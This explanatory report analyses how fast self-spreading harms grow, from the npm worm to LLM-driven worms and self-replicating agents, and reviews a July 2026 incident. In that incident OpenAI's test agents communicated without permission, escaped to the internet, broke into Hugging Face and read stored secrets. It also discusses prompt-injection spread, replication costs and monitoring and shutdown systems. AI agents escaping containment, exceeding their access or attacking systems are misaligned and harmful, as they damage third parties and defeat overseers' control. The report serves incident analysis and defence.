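In September 2025, a worm spread through npm, the main public library of reusable JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key to the developer's npm account, it published infected versions of that developer's other packages.

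Security researchers counted about 40 infected packages on 15 September and more than 180 a day later. This implies a doubling time of about 11 hours, although part of the rise came from researchers finding packages that were already infected. Growth was also uneven, since a single stolen key could give access to many packages at once. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later put the total at more than 500.

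GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads containing the worm's code. Moore and colleagues had simulated this kind of content filtering, but here one company could do it alone because every package passes through npm.

Unlike the npm worm, which followed the same fixed steps on every computer, a worm driven by a language model can work out a different attack for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of such a worm. The worm ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the machines it had taken over. New infections therefore cost the attacker nothing, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

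*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes 15 seven-day experiments with a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Growing from one machine to 20 takes a little over four doublings, so the average doubling time was about 1.6 days if the growth took the whole week. Growth was probably faster at first, because a worm on such a small network soon runs short of new machines to infect. But the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and better-protected machines would probably have slowed the worm.

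### Instructions passed from agent to agent

Some harms could spread between AI agents without anyone breaking into a computer. An AI assistant that reads email may mistake text in a message for an instruction from its user. If the text tells the assistant to forward the message, the instruction can reach other assistants and spread again. Researchers demonstrated this kind of self-spreading instruction in 2024, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

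When a harmful instruction spreads between AI assistants, the doubling time depends on how often they read their messages and how many of them obey. Suppose assistants check for messages once an hour, each affected assistant forwards the instruction to 20 others, and one in ten obeys. Each affected assistant then affects two more, so the number of new cases doubles every hour.

If only one in 25 assistants obeyed the instruction, each one that did would affect 0.8 others on average, and the instruction would die out. Developers can therefore stop the spread by making assistants better at ignoring such text, without anyone having to respond within the hour. However, many assistants use the same few models, so an instruction that works on one may work on a large share of the others.

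### Agents that obtain computing power

An agent could also spread by obtaining computers on which to run copies of itself. If it pays for them, its growth rate is

growth rate = surplus income per copy per day / cost of a new copy

Surplus income is what a copy earns beyond its own running costs. If N copies each have a surplus of s dollars a day, they can spend N × s dollars a day on growth. If each new copy costs c dollars, this buys N × s/c copies a day. The number added is proportional to the number that already exist, so growth is exponential with a daily rate of r = s/c.

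Suppose each copy has a surplus of $20 a day and a new copy costs $200. The growth rate is then 0.1 per day, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.1, or about seven days.

This assumes that the copies pool their money and that new ones start earning immediately. If each copy had to save $200 by itself, doubling would take ten days. If they pooled their money but each new copy needed a week to start earning, it would take about 11 days.

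The surplus can easily disappear because it is the difference between two larger amounts. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. If rent is $40 a day, a copy has to earn $60 a day to have $20 left over. If its daily earnings fell to $50, the doubling time would lengthen to 14 days, and if they fell to $40, growth would stop.

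Copies that take over other people's machines do not have this problem. Their growth rate depends on how quickly each copy can seize another machine. Suppose, again hypothetically, that this takes four hours. The number of copies would then double every four hours, or 18 times in three days, turning one copy into about 262,000 if there were enough vulnerable machines. In the same three days, the number of copies that buy computing power would increase by only 35%.

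Shutting down copies lowers their daily growth rate by the share shut down each day. If the copies that buy computing power lose 5% of their number every day, they double every 14 days. At 10%, their number stops growing, because the average copy survives for ten days and earns just enough to replace itself. A cloud provider that took a week to find and close each copy's account could therefore make their number shrink. Defenders would have to remove each copy within about four hours to stop the growth of copies that seize a machine every four hours.

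### Tests of replication

Researchers have tested whether models can carry out the steps of replication, but have not yet measured a population of AI copies doubling on the open internet.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 11 simplified replication tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and maintaining access to them. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, and thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

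AISI took the tasks from a larger set described in *RepliBench*, which found in 2025 that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. Those weaknesses would slow an agent that paid for its own computing, because it would repeatedly need new accounts.

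METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also examined whether they could replicate without permission. In November 2025, it considered the risk low for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This finding does not cover how fast such a group could grow.

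The best evidence on speed comes from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. In one experiment, an agent copied itself to a second server, that copy made another on a third, and the third made one on a fourth, with no human help after the first instruction. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each.

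If every copy kept replicating at this pace, their number would double every 54 minutes. But the model in that experiment succeeded in only 33% of its attempts in the main tests, excluding refusals. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 hours. When a larger model also had to start its copy on the next attack, it succeeded in two of 32 runs. At that rate, doubling would take about 10 hours.

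AI models are quickly getting better at installing copies of other models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a copy of an open-weight model in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. They could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

These doubling times are probably too short for real networks. Each laboratory target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, the agent already knew its address, and every server had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues thought finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. O'Reilly, an outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of no one who had spread malware this way in the wild.

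A smaller model can run on cheaper machines, which are far more common. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests on internet-connected household devices such as Android TV boxes and smart ovens. Zhou and Freeman expected a model that spread across such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman projected in October 2026 that small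 models would match that result by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. Small models that could copy themselves might follow soon after.

### What slows copying

The need for computing power slows an agent's spread even when the agent steals that power. The larger of Palisade's models takes up about 119 gigabytes, while Slammer, the worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds, fitted in a single 404-byte message. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A smaller model can be sent faster and runs on more machines, but is more likely to make a mistake during the attack.

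An agent can avoid the transfer by copying only its instructions and using a model on someone else's servers. The company that runs the model can then cut off every copy.

When vulnerable machines are scarce, an agent takes longer to find each new one. If it has to examine 50 machines to find a suitable one, and spends ten minutes on each, it needs more than eight hours per copy. Scarcity may also cap the total damage, but without leaving much time for a response. If the internet has 10,000 suitable servers, agents starting from one copy need about 13 doublings to reach them all, which takes little more than a day if each doubling takes two hours.

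The need for money and the risk of being shut down by providers mainly slow AI agents that rent computers. Each new account requires a payment and perhaps an identity check, and a larger population of agents has to open more accounts, which makes it easier to notice. Banks and cloud companies can act against these agents even if nobody can stop the crimes that fund the agents.

Stolen machines have no such checkpoint. Zhou and Freeman warn that copies on household devices would be hard to shut down because no one can do it from a central place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that defenders on a company's network can still disconnect machines, cancel stolen passwords and repair flaws. They first have to notice the copying, which produces large file transfers and unusual GPU activity, but Air and colleagues point out that ordinary AI work does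 too.

### Hutchins's case against machine speed

Marcus Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that attacks reached machine speed long before AI. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in less than a day, and the Slammer worm of 2003 reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017.

Language models are slow compared with WannaCry, which could infect hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process a text the length of his article.

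Hutchins accepts that AI could automate the work attackers still do by hand, such as moving through a company's network. But in most networks a simple script could do this too. He thinks criminals have not automated it because they already succeed often enough and can buy most of the tools and access they need from other criminals. Breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT appeared.

Hutchins also cites an AISI test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model widely regarded as the best at hacking. The model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people instead.

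Hutchins's remedy is hardening, which means making a network resistant before an attack. A company can store login details where an intruder cannot read them, give every machine a different administrator password, and block unnecessary connections between employees' computers. Staff should have only the access they need. He wants analysts to deal with the few attackers who get past these defences, rather than compensate for missing defences.

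Hardening works against attacks of any speed because it lowers the reproduction number, the average number of other machines an intruder reaches from each compromised one. If separate passwords and blocked connections reduce that number from two to 0.8, the attack dies out whether each step takes a day or a second. A company that relies on reacting quickly has to become faster whenever its attackers do.

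### Attacks in 2026

The 2026 evidence supports Hutchins on raw speed. Even if Palisade's agents never failed, they would take 54 minutes to double in number, about 380 times as long as the Slammer worm took. Anthropic expects doubling to take days.

Hutchins's claim that few criminals use AI is more doubtful. Coker reports Microsoft's finding that attackers use it to find flaws, write malware and tailor deceptive messages to their victims. Some have begun to run fully autonomous attacks, such as the JadePuffer campaign, which researchers identified in July. Attackers got in through flaws in internet-facing software in 24% of incidents in 2026, up from 15% in 2025, and Coker considers AI a likely reason. These figures do not show how many attackers used AI. Microsoft also sells security products, like the companies Hutchins accuses of exaggeration.

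Microsoft agrees with Hutchins that the attackers are not using new methods. Its own security testers found that most of the weaknesses they exploited had nothing to do with AI. They blamed companies for giving accounts too much permanent access. These findings support the case for hardening systems.

Microsoft and Hutchins disagree about whether defenders also need AI. Microsoft recommends it to match the attackers' speed, and AI Impacts lists faster detection and response as a counterargument to fears about AI's speed. Hutchins replies that a defending AI has the harder job, since it must locate the attacker and check whether its countermeasures have worked, while an attacking AI only has to reach its goal. Even a fast defending AI would lose time if it had to wait for a manager's permission.

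AI can also let a worm vary its attacks. Slammer could exploit only one flaw, so a single filter could stop it everywhere. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested tailored its attack to each machine, and it used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. Defenders may therefore have to find and repair many weaknesses while such a worm is spreading. A worm that doubles every day or two but keeps finding new ways in could eventually do more damage than a much faster one that a single update can stop.

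Hardening also requires an able and willing owner. A company can follow Hutchins's advice, but someone with a cheap television box usually cannot, and the manufacturer may never issue an update. The Express Tribune reports that Anthropic, too, recommended strengthening systems against self-copying agents. For household devices, manufacturers would have to do most of that work.

The table gives a plausible doubling time for each route while vulnerable targets are still plentiful.

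| Route | Plausible doubling time | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading software without AI | Seconds to half a day | Well: real outbreaks from Slammer to the npm worm |
| AI-driven worm on a company network | 1 to 2 days, perhaps less at first | Partly: laboratory experiments on a deliberately vulnerable network |
| Instructions passed from agent to agent | About an hour | Poorly: researchers have demonstrated the spread, but the speed comes from a hypothetical example |
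| Model copying itself to stolen servers with GPUs | 1 to 10 hours | Poorly: real copying times, but researchers supplied easy targets |
| Small model copying itself to household devices | Days | Poorly: Anthropic's estimate, for models that cannot yet complete every step reliably |
| Agents that buy computing power | A week or more | Poorly: hypothetical income and costs |

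## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident: spread and response compared

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began communicating with each other without permission. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Outside investigators counted the agents involved and both companies published timelines, so the spread can be compared with the response almost hour by hour. All times are in UTC.

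### How quickly the agents joined

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted the agents on the main message board. The board began with one agent's request for help at about 23:00 on 8 July. The doubling times in the last column follow from their counts.

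| Time | Agents on the board | Average doubling time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 1 | — |
| 3 hours later | 53 | 31 minutes |
| 6 hours later | 76 | 5.8 hours |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | 29 hours |

The early doubling time was therefore about half an hour, but this estimate is very rough and depends heavily on when the count starts. The agent that founded the board had been writing test entries there since 16:01, according to OpenAI, and other agents were already using a different board by 17:00. If the count starts at 16:01, the doubling time is an hour and three-quarters.

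The agents that joined the board were among the tens of thousands OpenAI had already launched, not copies that agents had made of themselves. After six hours, 76 agents were on the board. If the number had kept doubling every 31 minutes, there would have been about 2,800.

A model without doubling fits the early counts. Suppose 93 agents were looking in the right place, and in each three-hour period 57% of those who had not yet found the board did so. The board would then have 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six. This is weak evidence, since many models fit two counts, and the growing number of messages may have made the board easier to find. But growth would be expected to slow in this way if a small pool of agents were running out.

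The later growth depended partly on OpenAI's launch schedule. Many more agents joined after the company launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Without new launches, the number that joined could not have exceeded the number already running.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. An agent then showed that it could obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server, and the share rose to more than 90%. If the rise lasted until about 16:00, when the attack dominated the board, the share doubled roughly every five hours. It could not have kept doubling for long, because 20% reaches 100% after 2.3 doublings.

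The five-hour figure is more useful for judging the response because it is based on agents that were doing harm. Most of them were already on the board, so new launches distort the figure less. It is also a rare measurement of how fast a harmful project can spread through messages between agents, although agents could choose whether to join and some declined.

### What the investigators could examine

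The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and response. The agent counts therefore come from outsiders, but the response times come only from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, and they estimated that the copy contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

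The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. These problems make the exact counts uncertain but probably do not change the overall pattern of a fast start, a slowdown and a second rise.

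### Hugging Face's response

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The first of roughly 17,600 recovered actions was at 02:28 on Thursday 9 July, and the last was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
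| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 |

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were first active on an outside machine on Thursday and entered Hugging Face's production systems only on Saturday. The Thursday start therefore does not mean that Hugging Face overlooked an intruder for four and a half days.

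The daily totals also did not double steadily. They fell by 70% on Friday, rose almost sevenfold on Saturday once the agents found a way in, and halved on Sunday. Two-thirds of the actions took place over the weekend.

A Hugging Face server first returned internal data at 04:38 on Saturday. The agents ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Someone who recognized the leak immediately would have had eleven and a half hours to act before the first command, and up to a day before the agents gained that access.

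The intrusion lasted until Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates detection of the attack to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. noze reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity enough or put them together in time. If a responder recognized the attack on Monday, detection took about two days, and deliberation, authorization and execution together took at most about 14 hours.

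The weekend probably contributed to the detection delay, though Hugging Face has not said how many people were on duty. It has since changed its alerts to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

The attack slowed partly for reasons other than the response. At about 01:30 on Sunday, many agents stopped at the same time, including all those investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues did not know why, but suspected that an outside process had ended their runs. This probably explains at least part of Sunday's fall in activity, so a calculation that assumed continued doubling would overstate the harm caused by the second day's delay. The remaining agents still did harm, including copying some of Hugging Face's private source code early on Monday.

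Hugging Face first tried to work out what the intruders had done by analyzing the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked material that looked like an attack. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not say how much time the failed attempts took, but it advised other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

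It announced the intrusion three days after cutting access. The delay did not prolong the intrusion, but it may have delayed OpenAI's discovery of its own role.

### OpenAI's response

Agents at OpenAI began communicating without permission during training on 12 May. By 26 May they had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and around then an internal team saw examples of both.

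The next warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July, the agents used that service so heavily that it failed. On Sunday 5 July, an alert led responders to investigate again, and this time they found that someone, in fact the agents, had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down the same day, and a rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet again.

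OpenAI did not notice the new communication or the attack on Hugging Face while they were happening. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it asked as a customer whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported suspicious activity again. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and taken control of more of the company's research systems.

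The link to Hugging Face emerged almost by accident on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's internal service in its evidence. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, but the companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared evidence instead of discussing customer data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

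Stopping every related model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but found another version still running on 29 July. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop the last one even though it ran all these models itself, whereas the PHP repair had depended on thousands of separate operators. Nothing suggests that this version did harm in that time.

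### Which delays took the time

The table assigns the lost time to the four delays. It treats May and June as an earlier round of the same problem, because OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by dealing with the problem in those months.

| Company | Interval | Length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First message between agents to the alert of 27 June | 46 days | Detection |
| OpenAI | Alert of 27 June to shutting down the service on 5 July | 8 days | Deliberation |
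| OpenAI | First message on the new board to the alert of 19 July | 10.5 days | Detection |
| OpenAI | Alert of 19 July to the first stopped tests | 5.5 hours | Deliberation and authorization |
| OpenAI | First stopped tests to the last related model | 10 days | Execution |
| Hugging Face | First leaked data to recognition of the attack | About 2 days | Detection |
| Hugging Face | Recognition to cutting access | At most about 14 hours | Deliberation, authorization and execution |

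Some of these assignments are debatable. The detection delay ends when someone recognizes a possible emergency. A team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in late May, but the company has not said that anyone on the team recognized one. One could still argue that detection ended when the team saw the messages.

The eight days from 27 June count as deliberation because responders had the signal but reached the wrong conclusion about what to do. Better detection would not have shortened this period. OpenAI's published timeline does not separate the time spent judging the 19 July alert from the time spent getting permission to stop the tests. It also doesn't indicate that anyone had recommended stopping them earlier and been refused, so authorization seems to have added little delay.

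If any intrusion into another company was intolerable, OpenAI had about 54 hours to act in July, from the first message on the new board to the first data leak from Hugging Face. OpenAI took about 259 hours to begin stopping the tests, nearly five times as long. By then Hugging Face had been free of the intruders for six days, so OpenAI's response protected only its own systems.

The agents' fast spread had little effect on this outcome. Even if the number of attackers had doubled every ten hours instead of every five, a response that began on 19 July would have come too late. But if OpenAI had received an alert when the board began and reacted as it did on 19 July, it would have begun to stop the tests two days before the first leak.

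### Missed warnings or a badly built test

One explanation for the incident is that OpenAI's staff saw the warnings but did not escalate them. Different people at the company saw the unauthorized messages in late May and on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

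Another explanation is that OpenAI built the test badly. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many were probably impossible, so agents with a lot of time had a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later trial, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

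Events after 5 July support the second explanation. OpenAI stopped the agents, repaired the flaw it had found and restarted the tests. Within a day, agents had reached the internet by another route. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, it might only have repaired the flaw and restarted sooner. noze similarly blames much of the damage at Hugging Face on ordinary configuration errors, including an account with far more access than it needed.

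The failure to escalate also made the restart more dangerous. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know this. If they had known how the agents were cooperating, they might have kept the tests paused until they could prevent the cooperation. The outage shows that OpenAI could stop the tests when it thought the problem was serious enough.

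Poor escalation best explains the eight-day delay between 27 June and 5 July. The delay of ten and a half days in July was more a fault of the environment, because OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time if staff had reacted as quickly as they did on 19 July.

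This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had beforehand. An alert also does not guarantee action, as the decision of 27 June showed.

The responders' mistake that day is understandable, because activity in a test of hacking ability is supposed to look like an attack. Communication between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart was a much clearer sign of trouble and could have triggered a pre-authorized pause. The missed warning exposed another company's systems, whereas a false alarm would have delayed a test that OpenAI could restart.

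## Response times for AI incidents and AI progress

Five weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI announced a rule for pausing its training runs and tests. Legislators have also set time limits, but these apply to reporting an incident. Legislators also have to keep up with AI progress, which is slower than an incident, but the abilities of AI models are still doubling every few months while a law can take a year or more.

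### OpenAI's alert, pause and halt times

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and, where available, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

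If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to carry out such a pause. A central system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The output also stops if the system breaks down.

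The 30-minute alert time starts when the monitoring picks something up, so it covers only the end of the detection delay. An agent that no detector notices could run for weeks. The August rule closes the gap in July's monitoring by covering all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing these models use to produce output.

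The next 30 minutes cover deliberation and most of the authorization delay, since teams that follow the rule should not need further permission. The 35 seconds cover execution, but only on OpenAI's own machines. Halting an agent does not repair a server it has broken into or stop a copy running elsewhere.

The three times total about 61 minutes. The share of agents attacking Hugging Face doubled roughly every five hours. At that rate, a harm would grow by about 15% between the first suspicion and the halt. A harm that doubled every ten minutes would grow 67-fold in the same period.

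### Why the default matters

OpenAI's hacking test continued after the alert of 27 June because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, staff who want a test to continue must justify it with evidence, and the test stops if they are still unsure after half an hour. They can then keep investigating for as long as they like with the agents stopped.

Suppose OpenAI receives 100 critical alerts, of which 10 are real. Within half an hour, staff confirm 5 of the real alerts and rule out 60 of the 90 false ones, leaving 35 unclear. If tests continue by default while staff investigate, five real incidents continue too. If tests pause by default, all ten real incidents stop, but 30 false alerts also cause unnecessary interruptions.

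An unclear alert in this example has a one-in-seven chance of being real. Suppose the investigation needs another six hours and the harm doubles every five hours. Under the act-or-wait formula, pausing is better if a needless pause would do less than about 22% of the damage done by a real incident that staff stop at once. Interrupting a test usually wastes some computing time and delays a result, so this condition is often easy to meet, but interrupting a large training run does more damage.

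The rule helps less when the people on duty are confident and wrong. The responders on 27 June had correctly traced the network activity to the hacking test, so they might well have called the alert false within 30 minutes. Staff also decide for themselves what counts as conclusive, and they may accept weak evidence if each pause delays an important project. A record of every cleared alert, reviewed later by someone outside the project, would make this harder.

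### The incident of 20 September

The rule was about a month old when an agent in training reached the internet without permission. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

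Detection was therefore fast, but the rest of the response took five times the half hour that the rule allows for a decision. It is unclear how much of that time staff spent deciding what to do and how much they lost because they thought the run had already stopped. The answer affects how much Control Room, which OpenAI described seven weeks later, would have helped. A reliable halt within 35 seconds would have removed nearly all of the delay if the stopping mechanism was at fault, but none if nobody had yet decided to stop the run.

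This agent was sending questions to a chatbot, an activity that does not grow by doubling, but a harm that doubled every hour would have grown more than sixfold in the 2 hours and 42 minutes between the first query and the halt.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the incident was the first of its kind OpenAI had disclosed since its August measures. The company again paused training of its most capable models. The failed automatic stop is also a warning about harms that double within minutes, because automatic shutdown may be the only response fast enough for them.

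### Legal deadlines for reporting

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

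These are all deadlines for telling an authority what happened, and none limits how long the company can take to stop the harm. Each period starts only when the company learns of the incident, so the deadlines exclude the detection delay, which was the longest part of OpenAI's response in July.

The table shows how many times a harm could double within each limit. The third row adds up OpenAI's alert, pause and halt times.

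| Limit | Length | Doublings at 10 minutes each | Doublings at 1 hour each | Doublings at 1 day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halt after a decision | 35 seconds | 0.06 | 0.01 | Almost none |
| OpenAI: alert | 30 minutes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI: whole sequence | 61 minutes | 6 | 1 | 0.04 |
| California: imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 144 | 24 | 1 |
| EU: critical infrastructure | 2 days | 288 | 48 | 2 |
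| New York | 72 hours | 432 | 72 | 3 |
| EU: cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 720 | 120 | 5 |
| EU: death | 10 days | 1,440 | 240 | 10 |
| California: other incidents; EU: other serious harm | 15 days | 2,160 | 360 | 15 |

No real harm could double hundreds of times, because 33 doublings from a single machine would exceed 8 billion machines. A harm that doubled every hour would therefore reach saturation within a day and a half, before either state's report was due. Even with a doubling time of one day, a harm could grow eightfold before New York's three-day deadline and almost 33,000-fold before California's 15-day deadline.

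A company can stop an incident long before it reports it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements among others, treats response and reporting as separate tasks. Response teams investigate and contain the incident. The company also analyses whether it has to report the incident and, if so, draws on what the teams have learned.

The July attack shows that a reporting deadline can do little about an incident already under way. A 72-hour limit that started when OpenAI discovered its role would have expired ten days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, and a 15-day limit would have expired 22 days after the cutoff. OpenAI actually disclosed its role a day after discovering it.

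Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. If one developer's agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment, an authority that hears about it can warn other developers within days. Those developers could then detect an escape sooner, or fix the flaw before their own agents find it. Reporting within 72 hours may be quick enough for this, whereas reporting after 15 days leaves other developers exposed for two weeks.

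Shorter deadlines also produce less complete reports. OpenAI still had a related model running ten days after it began stopping its tests in July, so a report written after three days would have missed this. A brief early warning followed by corrections would avoid most of this problem.

### Who could order a shutdown

American politicians have proposed ways to stop a dangerous AI model but disagree about who should control them. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of a shutdown with the companies. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a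 kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

Leaving the switch with the company is faster, because its staff see the alert first and control the machines. But they bear the cost of a shutdown, so they may be reluctant to order one. A government official could overrule a company that hesitates or refuses, but would have to hear about the danger first and would probably want advice before acting.

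Suppose the company informs the government after 72 hours, and the secretary takes another 12 hours to consult experts and sign an order. A harm that doubles daily would grow 11-fold in those 84 hours. If the company instead telephoned within an hour of its first alert, and the secretary still took 12 hours, the harm would grow by less than 50%. The power to give the order therefore saves little time without a rule requiring early notification.

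A working emergency plan would need an observable trigger, a deputy for the secretary, and a statement of what evidence allows a company to restart. Regular tests, as in Newsom's order, are worth having because the automatic stop of 20 September failed when OpenAI needed it.

Such an order cannot reach every model. Experts cited by Stan point out that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure can stop the models, and that a company may not control all of the centres. A plan for models that had copied themselves to stolen servers would have to involve cloud providers, internet companies and foreign governments.

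Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, welcomes a White House agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A hotline can help the other government learn of a danger sooner, but each government still has to decide what to do and find someone with the power to do it.

### Doublings between a bill and a law

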